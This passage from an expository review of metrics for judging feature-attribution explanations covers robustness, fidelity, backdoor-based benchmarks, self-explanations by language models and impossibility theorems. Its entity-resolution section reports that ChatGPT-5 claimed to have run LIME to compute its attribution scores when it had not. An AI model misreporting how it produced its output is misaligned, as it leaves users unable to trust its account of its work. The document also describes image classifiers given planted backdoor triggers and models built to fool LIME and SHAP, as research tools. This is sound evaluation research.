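Văduva and colleagues compared CIES with the stability of the predictions themselves. The rank correlation was 0.72 for random forests, so for those models the index partly measures how smooth the model is. The correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the other models. These weaker correlations don't prove that the explanation method caused the rest of the variation, because a prediction can stay the same while the inputs that determine it change, as with the max function.

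### Average and worst-case changes

CIES averages over noisy copies, while the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity measure the worst case, so the two approaches can lead to very different conclusions. If a tester adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the max example, starting from (1.00, 0.99), the gradient switches in about 24 percent of the copies. The average change is therefore 0.34, but the largest is 1.41. With noise of 0.001, the switch practically never happens, and a tester who relied on random copies would report a perfectly robust explanation.

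Văduva and colleagues converted the worst-case Lipschitz ratio to a scale on which 1 is best and compared it with CIES. Random forests scored 0.84 on the converted ratio and CatBoost 0.31, although their CIES scores were almost equal at 0.93 and 0.92. The researchers attribute the difference to erratic features low in the ranking, which CIES largely ignores. Units may also matter, because CIES cancels them and the Lipschitz ratio doesn't. By default, SHAP's usual software for tree models explains a probability for random forests but an unbounded score for CatBoost. CatBoost still scored only 0.49 when the researchers averaged the ratio over the noisy copies, so using the worst case instead of the average can't explain the whole gap.

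Random copies are also a poor way to find the worst case. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAFARI*, compared random sampling with a directed search on three image collections, using the same number of samples for each method. The largest changes that random sampling found were less than half as large as those the search found. Published max-sensitivity values based on random sampling are therefore likely to be too low.

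The average change in the explanation matters more for rounding errors and sensor noise, because nobody chooses them. The worst case matters when someone has an interest in the explanation, because people can deliberately alter an input to change its explanation without changing its prediction. Huang and colleagues recommend reporting both the largest change and the probability of a large change under random noise.

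Training a network to resist worst-case changes to its inputs can also make its explanations more stable. Huang and colleagues found this on all three of their data sets, with some loss of accuracy. Kamath and colleagues found the same benefit on small data sets, but not reliably on ImageNet. With random noise and no tolerance for shifts, such training raised the overlap on ImageNet from 29 to 56 percent for DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with a baseline. It lowered the overlap from 26 to 19 percent for integrated gradients and from 38 to 17 percent for plain gradients.

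## Testing the metrics against known reasons and against one another

Every fidelity or robustness score depends on choices such as the replacement value or the amount of noise, so a good score may reflect those choices more than the explanation. Researchers can check a metric by applying it where they already know the model's reasons, or by comparing its results with those of other metrics. The fraud detector's label, for example, depends only on *a*, so a sound fidelity test of its labels should give "country" a higher score than "night". Real networks don't come with a readable formula, so researchers plant a reason in the data or in the model. (The inventors of F-Fidelity needed no planted reason, because they only checked whether scores fell as they added errors to an explanation.)

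### Planting the reason in the data

Baer and colleagues generated artificial time series of 150 points, each consisting of random noise and one pattern at a random position. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. In four data sets, the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it lasted 60 time points in class 1 and 30 in class 0. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each data set and explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion.

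Each explanation received two scores. One was the degradation score, with zero or random noise as the replacement value and as many masked points as the pattern had. The other measured how well the attribution located the pattern. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of points so far that belong to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall, AUC-PR, is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking it equals the pattern's share of the series, *P*/*N*, so Baer and colleagues rescaled it to make chance level zero:

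$$\text{AUC-PR}'=\frac{\text{AUC-PR}-P/N}{1-P/N}$$

The two scores were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 within the classes of each data set. They should rise and fall together if removal tests give higher scores to explanations that find the pattern. The location score was higher for class 1 on seven of the eight data sets, while the removal score was higher for class 0 on six. For example, when feature occlusion explained the ResNet on waves of different heights, its location score was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. Its removal score, with zero as the replacement value, was 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1.

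In the published scores, the reversal also depended on the network. Averaged over explanation methods and replacement values, the ResNet's removal scores were higher for class 0 on all six data sets with a pulse, wave or trend. InceptionTime's were higher for class 1 on five of the eight data sets, in line with the location scores. The removal score therefore seems to depend partly on how the network reacts to masking.

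The main objection to this kind of test is that a network may not use the planted feature as intended. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network can recognize a level shift from its edges alone, in which case an attribution that correctly marks only the edges gets a poor location score. In the data sets with patterns of different lengths, a network that distinguishes 30 time points from 60 has to register where the short pattern stops, so some of the evidence for class 0 lies outside the pattern. Fifteen of the 16 networks were at least about 90 percent accurate, but accuracy doesn't show which points they used. The study gives good evidence that a high removal score doesn't mean an attribution has found the distinguishing part of the data, but weaker evidence that the removal score failed to measure which points the network used.

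### Planting the reason in the model

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, try to control what the network uses to classify images. They retrain it on images, some of which have a small trigger pattern and a false label, so the network learns to give that label whenever the trigger is present. Security researchers call this a backdoor. When the network gives the false label to a new image with the trigger, a correct explanation should highlight the trigger.

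The test then restores the pixels with the highest attributions to their values in the clean image. If the highest attributions fall on the trigger, restoring a few pixels should bring back the original label. This is a removal test with a natural replacement value, since an image without its trigger is an ordinary photograph.

Yang and colleagues grade benchmarks on four criteria. The test should leave the model unchanged, keep inputs similar to those the model was trained on, have a verifiable correct answer, and produce a score that changes when the attribution changes. Ordinary pixel removal fails the second criterion, and ROAR fails the first because it retrains the network. They give their own benchmark 3.5 points out of 4 and the others between 2 and 3. These grades are their own judgment, and whether their benchmark meets the first criterion is open to dispute, because planting the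 backdoor also requires retraining. The test does explain the same network that it scores, but that network is the retrained one rather than the original that people wanted to explain.

A backdoor trigger is an unusually simple reason for a prediction because it is small and sufficient on its own. A network that recognizes a dog may instead combine many weak clues, and a method that reliably finds triggers may do worse on such a network. Even a backdoored network may respond to only one corner of the trigger.

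### The case against an ideal answer

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to scoring explanations by their similarity to an ideal answer. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. If a tester compares the explanations of all these models with the same ideal answer, explanations that hide the differences between the models score best.

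In one example, two linear models make similar predictions. The first gives its two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Several common metrics compare only the order and signs of the attributions with those of the weights. The weights have the same order and signs in both models, so these metrics give any explanation the same score for both, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model. A linear model's weights are also the same for every input, so the metrics favor giving the same explanation for every input.

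The example shows that these particular metrics are coarse, but a metric that compared the sizes of the attributions would detect the difference. The objection is stronger for images, where testers often count an explanation as correct if it highlights the object. Two networks can recognize the same dog from different pixels, so a single outline can't be the right answer for both. The objection applies less to a backdoor trigger because the trigger is specific to one model.

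Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE that needs neither an ideal answer nor masked inputs. For each input, AXE takes the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the *k* real examples closest to the input on those features alone. It then predicts the model's label for the input from the model's labels for those neighbors. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is correct.

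Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models built from credit and crime data to deceive LIME and SHAP. On real inputs, each model bases its decisions on a protected feature, either race or gender. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, it switches to a harmless feature, which then appears in the explanation as the reason. A metric passed if it gave the explanation naming the protected feature a better score than those naming the harmless ones. AXE passed for all ten models. A removal metric that alters the top feature and measures the change in output failed for three, and a companion metric that alters the unimportant features failed for seven.

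Judging by the published averages, the first removal metric did worse than its three failures suggest. For two of the models on which it passed, explanations naming neither the protected feature nor the harmless one scored about ten times higher than the correct explanation. These failures occur because the removal metrics alter the input, and the models behave differently on altered inputs. A removal metric can therefore measure a model's behavior on artificial inputs correctly and still give the wrong result for real ones.

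AXE has a serious weakness of its own, because it measures whether a feature predicts the model's label, not whether the model uses that feature. If payments from a new country are always in a foreign currency and other payments never are, "currency" gets the same perfect score as "country", even though the fraud detector never uses the currency.

Class imbalance also inflates AXE scores. Suppose again that 10 percent of payments come from a new country and that the features are independent. The explanation "online" is unrelated to the label, but most neighbors of any payment are legitimate. With enough neighbors, AXE always predicts "legitimate" and scores 90 percent, although it gets every fraud case wrong. Like a label-flip test, AXE needs separate scores for each class and a random control.

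### Whether a metric ranks methods consistently

Researchers can check whether a metric's results are consistent even without a known answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrowed this idea from psychological testing, which distinguishes validity (measuring the right thing) from reliability (measuring it consistently). *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Lörcher and Huber, 2024) reused the 2019 paper's checks.

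Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions with four methods, including SHAP. They added an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. They measured how far the network's output fell when they replaced the most relevant pixels first, how far it fell when they replaced the least relevant first, and how well each pixel's attribution correlated with the effect of replacing that pixel alone. They ran each test with the mean color and with random colors as the replacement.

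To find out whether different images produced the same ranking of methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means chance. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. With random colors instead of the mean color, the 0.37 fell to 0.13.

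A low alpha is a reason to distrust scores for individual explanations, but an average over many images can still be useful. Suppose method A beats method B on 60 percent of images. The rankings from two random images then differ 48 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, so alpha is only 0.04. Over 10,000 images, however, A's lead is almost certainly real. The best method may also truly differ from image to image, in which case a valid metric should produce different rankings.

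The disagreements between metrics are harder to excuse. Removing the most relevant pixels first ranked SHAP and a gradient method highest, while removing the least relevant first favored the edge detector and ranked that gradient method last. The single-pixel metric's correlations were 0 to 0.34 with the first test and −0.22 to −0.09 with the second. The two versions of the first test, which replaced removed pixels with mean or random colors, agreed much better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

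Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversed order. First, an edge detector gives its lowest values to large plain areas, and painting these with the mean color removes little information, so the detector does well when the least relevant pixels are removed first. Second, SHAP and the gradient method produce negative as well as positive attributions, so for them the test began by removing pixels that supposedly counted against the label. On images the network was less confident about, the methods with negative attributions did better than random on this test.

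Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested whether the network's response to unfamiliar masks caused the inconsistency. They trained networks partly on masked images, with an objective that discourages overconfidence, and compared 12 explanation methods on eight metrics. The change usually improved consistency but sometimes reduced it. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the most relevant regions, and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that hides the least relevant. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore account for some, but not all, of the inconsistency.

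### Real explanations against random ones

Label-flip measures came last in the best-known comparison of metrics for text, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022). The paper starts from a case where two metrics contradict each other. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the label flips.

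They called the quality that a metric should have diagnosticity. It is the probability that metric *F* gives the better score to explanation *u* when *u* really is more faithful than *v*:

$$D(F)=P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so one study paired each real explanation with random scores, assuming the real one is nearly always more faithful. The real explanations came from LIME, single-word removal, gradients and integrated gradients, applied to two kinds of text classifier on three collections of film reviews and news.

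Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity and needed few runs of the model. Two correlation measures also did well but needed many more runs. The two label-flip measures did worst. One is whether removing the top word changes the label, and the other is what fraction of the words must be removed before the label changes.

The definition partly explains this result, because it counts only cases in which the real explanation scores strictly better. Ties count against the metric, and a yes-or-no measure produces many of them. With the flip rates that Serrano and Smith found on Yahoo Answers (9.2 percent for the top sentence, 1.8 percent for a random one), a flip measure could favor the real explanation in at most 9.2 percent of individual comparisons. But over 1,000 questions, the 7.4-point gap between those rates is about seven times its standard error. Chan and colleagues'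 result is a good reason not to judge a single explanation by whether a label flips, but it is much weaker evidence against a label-flip rate averaged over a large test set with a random control.

Distinguishing real explanations from random scores is also easy, and the comparison slightly favors metrics that resemble the explanation methods. Single-word removal scores a word by how far the probability falls without it, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. Zhao and Aletras add that unfamiliar inputs still weaken the two winning metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead edits a language model so that the true reason for an answer is known, then checks how often a metric gives the explanation with that reason the better score. This approach can also test metrics for explanations written in ordinary sentences.

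### Nine metrics on the same attributions

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) is a study of explanation methods, but its results also allow a broader comparison of metrics. Kavak and Wachinger scored older methods alongside variants of integrated gradients, some of which use large image generators to choose the baseline and the path. They used three image collections and two networks, a ResNet-50 and a transformer.

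Five of the nine metrics concern fidelity. Two of these are deletion and insertion. A third, faithfulness correlation, compares the summed attributions of random groups of pixels with how much the model's output falls when each group is masked. The other two, monotonicity correlation and faithfulness estimate, make similar comparisons but mask one group of pixels after another. Three more metrics check whether the pixels with the highest attributions lie on the object, and the ninth checks whether the map changes when the method explains a different class.

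The published averages cover 13 methods and settings tested on both networks. Ranking these 13 by each metric and comparing the result with the deletion ranking gives the following correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Metric | Rank correlation with deletion |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.93 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 |
| Insertion | 0.78 |
| Top pixels on the object (three metrics) | 0.37 to 0.74 |
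| Map changes with the class | 0.17 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.08 |

Four of the five fidelity metrics agreed fairly well. The real agreement is probably lower, because all five use the mean color as the replacement value, and several of the 13 entries are close variants that tend to succeed or fail together. A method's rank could still differ widely between metrics. The absolute value of the gradient, for example, came last on deletion but sixth on insertion.

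Monotonicity correlation is the outlier, although its name and purpose suggest that it measures the same thing. It gave the absolute gradient and the signed gradient identical scores, so it apparently ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Deletion takes this into account, which may explain part of the disagreement. But faithfulness estimate also gave those two methods identical scores and still agreed closely with deletion, so there must be another reason too. Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements, because certain fidelity metrics are provably not equivalent.

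Deconvolution, an older method that behaves much like an edge detector, shows why a tester needs more than one kind of metric. Kavak and Wachinger ran it only on the ResNet-50. Its maps were almost identical whichever class it explained, with a similarity of 0.9999, so they can't show why the network chose one class over another. Yet its highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 78 percent of images, compared with 71 percent for ordinary integrated gradients on both networks. Its deletion score was also better, at 0.16 against 0.26 (lower is better). Insertion, faithfulness correlation and the class test all revealed the problem.

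The metrics agreed most on which method ranked first. Integrated gradients averaged over 16 random-noise baselines came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. This is stronger evidence than ranking first on deletion alone, because the object and class metrics don't involve masking.

### An audit whose fidelity score runs backwards

Some audits combine several criteria into a single number. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose a trust score that averages a robustness score and a fidelity score. They tested it on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They used 253 records and audited the explanations for 30 of them.

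Their fidelity score masks the top *k* features with their means and computes

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k)|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where *f* is the model's output and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They interpret a value near 1 as a sign that masking noticeably changed the prediction. The formula has the opposite meaning, since an unchanged output gives exactly 1. The results fit the formula, because the scores generally fall as more features are masked. For the neural network, masking LIME's top three features gave 0.984, a change of 1.6 percent. The paper takes this as evidence that the three features are important, but it suggests that the network hardly needed them.

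With SHAP, the fidelity score for the tree-based model XGBoost was 0.620 whether the test masked 3 features or 82. By the formula, masking three features changed the model's output by an average of 38 percent of its original value, and masking another 79 did not increase that average. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model and conclude that the score has become uninformative. But the score would also stay constant if SHAP's top three features accounted for the whole effect, which would be an excellent result for SHAP, or if masking almost any three features had the same effect. A control that masked randomly chosen features would distinguish between these possibilities, but the audit does not report one.

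The data contain 3 "acceptable" records, 85 "precarious", 114 "alarming" and 51 "critical". Suppose *f* is the probability of the predicted class, which the paper doesn't specify, and the model is almost certain of every prediction. If masking made the model assign every record to the largest class, the score would be about 0.45, that class's share of the data. The observed 0.620 is higher, but the 30 audited records may have had a different class mix, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. With only three "acceptable" records in the whole data set, the audit can't support any conclusion about that class.

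The reversed reading carries over into the trust score. The last column below replaces the fidelity score with 1 minus its value, so that a larger change in output counts in the explanation's favor:

| Model and method | Robustness | Average fidelity as published | Trust score as published | Trust score with fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
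| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.518 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |

XGBoost with SHAP moves from third place to first, and the neural network with LIME drops from second place to last. The corrected column is still not a sound ranking, because it has no random control and so gives higher scores to models that react strongly to any masking. The published score has a worse flaw, since an explanation that always named the same three irrelevant features would be perfectly robust and score close to 1 on fidelity at *k* = 3.

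In the audit, SHAP's explanations changed less than LIME's when the researchers added noise to the inputs of the tree-based models. Some of the changes in LIME's explanations probably came from its own random sampling, which the audit didn't measure separately.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can produce an attribution for its own answer when a user asks for one, often in the same response. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* proposed testing these self-explanations with a form of label flip. The test assumes that if a model names certain words as important, it should not be able to make the same prediction without them. The results varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

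Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera. They used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten data sets. The models scored either whole fields, such as the price, or single words. The post-hoc methods were LEMON, a relative of LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the label flips.

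The fidelity test removed between 10 and 90 percent of the features, starting with those given the highest attributions, and tracked the F1 score of the predictions. Explanations were scored by the area under the curve of F1 against the percentage of features removed, where lower is better. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, and the post-hoc methods scored below 0.1.

The size of this gap depends partly on the metric. CERTA scores a field by how often changing it is necessary to flip the label, and the test favors methods that pick fields whose removal makes the predictions worse. LEMON learns from masked inputs, so the test favors it too. The F1 score also ignores pairs the model correctly labels as non-matches, so the test mostly evaluates explanations of matches.

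Teofili and colleagues also tested the self-explanations more directly. They asked each model to change a pair of records so that its answer would reverse, then gave the model the changed pair. For changes to whole fields, the answer reversed in 63 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model and prompt. In the other cases, the model had wrongly predicted its own behavior. The test needs no masking, because the model supplies the new values. CERTA scored 100 percent, but this is little evidence of its quality, because it searches for changes that flip the label.

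The self-explanations also depended on the wording of the request. Teofili and colleagues used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between explanations of the same pair under different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Since the records stay the same and the request changes, this comparison doesn't measure stability or robustness in the usual sense. A new prompt can also change how the model reaches its answer, so some of the differences between explanations may be correct.

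None of the models had run a formal explanation method to calculate their scores. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had calculated them, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, although it sometimes admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

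The self-explanations were still useful for narrowing CERTA's search. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method that collects the features the models named most often under the three prompts and has CERTA search only among those. Its fidelity score was within 0.01 of CERTA's on average, and the hybrid methods used one to two orders of magnitude less text than the full post-hoc methods. This suggests that the models usually listed the decisive features near the top, even when they ranked them badly.

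## Proofs about what the criteria can and cannot deliver together

Suppose again that every payment from a new country is in a foreign currency and no other payment is, so the two features carry the same information. A bank trains a detector that uses only the country, then retrains from a different random start and gets one that uses only the currency. Both detectors give every payment the same label, but a faithful ranking has to put the feature the detector uses first, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining is wrong for one of them.

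A better explanation method could not avoid this conflict, because masking the country would flip all of the country detector's fraud labels and none of the currency detector's.

### Rankings that survive retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this case into a theorem. No ranking of collinear features, meaning features that are correlated with one another, can be faithful, stable and complete. Let *φ*ⱼ(*f*) be the overall importance of feature *j* in model *f*, such as the average size of its SHAP values across the data. The three terms then mean:

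- Faithful: the ranking puts *j* above *k* whenever *φ*ⱼ(*f*) is greater than *φ*ₖ(*f*).
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Stable" here means stable across retrained models. The theorem doesn't restrict stability across repeated runs on one model. "Faithful" is narrower than fidelity because it only requires the ranking to follow the attributions, whether or not those attributions describe the model accurately.

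The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features *j* and *k* in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives *j* more importance and another that gives *k* more. A complete ranking has to put one feature higher, say *j*. If the ranking is stable, it puts *j* higher for every model. But a faithful ranking has to put *k* higher for the model that gives *k* more importance, so a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful.

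The Rashomon property follows from symmetry. Suppose swapping two features leaves the data statistically unchanged. Swapping those two inputs in any trained model then gives an equally accurate model with the two importances swapped. A training procedure that treats all features alike is equally likely to produce either model, so two retrained models rank the two features in opposite orders half the time.

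The proof is computer-checked, but an appendix notes that the result is close to a restatement of the Rashomon property. A side result in the same document wrongly gives the average correlation between a fixed ranking of *m* features and a random one as −1/(*m* − 1). With two features, the correlation is 1 or −1 equally often, so the average is 0.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how nearly interchangeable the features are. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the order of two features flipped between models about half the time when both had the same effect on the outcome. It flipped 19 percent of the time when the effects differed by about 10 percent, and never when they differed by 20 percent. With a correlation of 0.99, the order still flipped 50 percent of the time when the effects differed by 20 percent. For the same difference and a correlation of 0.9, two experiments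 conflict, with one giving a flip rate of 48 percent and the other zero.

### Ties and other ways out

The theorem does not apply when the features are uncorrelated or when the training procedure is built to favor certain features. It also does not apply when training involves no randomness, because it then produces only one model, though the choice between country and currency may be just as arbitrary.

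*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends giving up completeness and reporting ties. Its method, DASH, averages the importances over many retrained models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. Averages over a finite number of models almost never come out exactly equal, so a tie needs a rule, such as declaring one whenever chance could explain the difference. For features that do differ, keeping the flip rate at or below 5 percent takes about

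$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where Δ is the average difference in importance and *σ* is its standard deviation across models. For two closely related size measurements in a breast cancer data set, this comes to about 120 models.

A tie can also be wrong about a particular detector. "Country and currency matter equally" fairly describes what detectors trained on this data tend to use, but it is false of one that uses only the country. A researcher studying fraud may want the average across detectors, but a customer whose payment the bank has blocked needs an explanation of the detector that blocked it.

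### Class imbalance and the order of features

The class-imbalance result mentioned earlier comes from a simulation in *The Attribution Impossibility* with ten features in two groups of five. The 20 pairs of features within the same group each had a correlation of 0.8. With 30 models trained at each class ratio, the number of unstable pairs rose from 7 with balanced classes to 19 at a ratio of 1:3, and to all 20 at 1:5, 1:10 and 1:20.

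The count is a poor measure of how unstable each pair was. Elsewhere in the work, "unstable" means that the order differs in more than 10 percent of pairs of models. If the simulation used the same threshold, a pair counted as unstable when only two of the 30 models ranked it differently from the rest. But the worst pair was as unstable as possible at every unbalanced ratio, with 15 models ranking it one way and 15 the other.

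The proposed explanation is that a rare class provides less information to constrain the model. Another simulation, with a correlation of 0.9, fits this explanation, because deleting 10 percent of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. *The Attribution Impossibility* overstates the result when it concludes that instability is "essentially universal" in fraud detection and healthcare, since the simulation counted only strongly correlated pairs in artificial data. The result still gives testers a reason to compare explanation methods on the same trained model, because retraining an imbalanced detector between two label-flip tests may change which features the tests mask.

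### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a single model's attributions. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if, as noted earlier for integrated gradients, its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. When the baseline is a set of examples, as in SHAP, the model's average output over those examples is used. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

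The user wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to *δ*. For example, would a slightly higher income raise or lower the predicted risk? A model with a single feature shows why the attribution may not help. Take *x* = 1, a baseline of 0 and two models:

$$f(x)=x, \qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x\le 0.5\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>0.5\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in each. But a small increase in *x* raises the output of *f* and lowers that of *g*. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different attributions. For example, a model that equals 2 − *x* everywhere matches *g* near the input, but its attribution is −1.

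Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviors a user might want to tell apart. Any rule for deciding between the behaviors from the attribution then satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the rule's worst-case probability of recognizing one of the behaviors. A coin toss achieves equality, with one half for both. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to bend freely there. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

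These are worst-case results, so they don't show that attributions are useless for the networks people train in practice. To test more typical cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions predicted which way the output would move and whether the move would be unusually large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

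The test of direction may be unfair to SHAP and integrated gradients. It treated a higher attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2, the baseline is 0 and the feature's value is −1. The attribution is −2, although increasing the feature raises the output. A user who knew the baseline could correct for this by dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus the baseline. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, which avoids the problem because no value can be below the minimum.

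The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. A user can also query the model directly. If the output changes at most *L* times as fast as the feature, *n* random queries detect a change of at least *ε* with probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

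With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five queries give 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

The theorem also does not determine how well SHAP or integrated gradients will do in a label-flip test. With a single baseline input, the theorem covers only changes too small to reach the baseline, whereas masking sets a feature to its baseline value. In the one-feature example, masking changes the output by exactly 1 in both *f* and *g*, as the attribution predicts. An attribution can therefore correctly predict the effect of removing a feature without indicating how smaller changes to it would affect the output.

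### Useful advice against robustness

Robustness can conflict with usefulness even when the model doesn't change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can in general be both recourse sensitive and robust to small changes in the input. A recourse-sensitive method shows users a change that would get them the decision they want.

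Suppose a detector flags every payment between 400 and 600 euros, and a customer can change the amount by at most 110 euros. At 480 euros, the customer can avoid the flag only by lowering the amount, so the attribution should be negative. At 520 euros, only raising it works, so the attribution should be positive. An attribution that changes continuously between these points must be zero somewhere, and there it doesn't show which way to change the amount, even though an allowed change would avoid the flag. To show a direction at every amount in between, the attribution has to jump from negative to positive.

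Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One solution they discuss is to allow several attributions for one input. At 500 euros, the explanation could then show that either a decrease or an increase would work.

### An attempt at positive guarantees

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* tries to prove what explanations can deliver. Its Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) measures the average distance Δ that an explanation moves after some small change and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

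$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

Its axioms and component scores cover slight changes to the input, redundant features, updates to the model, and shifts in the data or over time.

The guarantee for input changes assumes that the output moves at most *L*_f times as far as the input, and the explanation at most *L*_E times as far as the output. For input changes of size up to *ε*, the score is then at least 1/(1 + *L*_E *L*_f *ε*), which is 0.625 when *L*_E is 3, *L*_f is 2 and *ε* is 0.1. But the assumption about the explanation already includes most of the robustness that a user would want to establish. It also excludes some correct explanations, because it requires inputs with the same output to have the same explanation. For example, a model that returns the larger of two numbers can give the same output whether the first or the second is larger, but the correct gradient differs between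 the two cases.

The guarantee for redundant features has a similar problem, because it assumes that the method already treats a merged pair of features consistently. The scoring rule can also penalize a correct explanation. Suppose a detector adds 1.5 to its score for a new country and 1.5 for a foreign currency, and the two always occur together. Each feature then gets an attribution of 1.5. The rule merges the inputs into one with a value of 2, whose correct attribution is 3. But it drops the old attribution for currency instead of adding it to the one for country, so it compares 3 with 1.5. The distance is 1.5 and the score is only 0.4.

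The component for model updates also covers retraining with a different seed, so the original conflict returns. If the country detector's attributions are (3, 0) and the currency detector's are (0, 3), a correct explanation changes by 4.24 and scores 0.19. A constant explanation scores 1, so *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* calls reliability necessary but not sufficient.

Its experiments do little to support the index. MCIR, the method with the best results, has zero drift "by construction", so its scores aren't measurements. Random attributions drifted less over time than integrated gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT on all three data sets in the main comparison. One of the published distances is negative, which the definition doesn't allow.

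### Fidelity metrics that reverse each other's rankings

Even for one model and one input, fidelity metrics can contradict each other without any error in measurement. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there are two explanations of the same output that they rank in opposite orders. They prove this for each pairing of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the model's score *s*:

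$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where *I* is a random change to the input. Lower is better.

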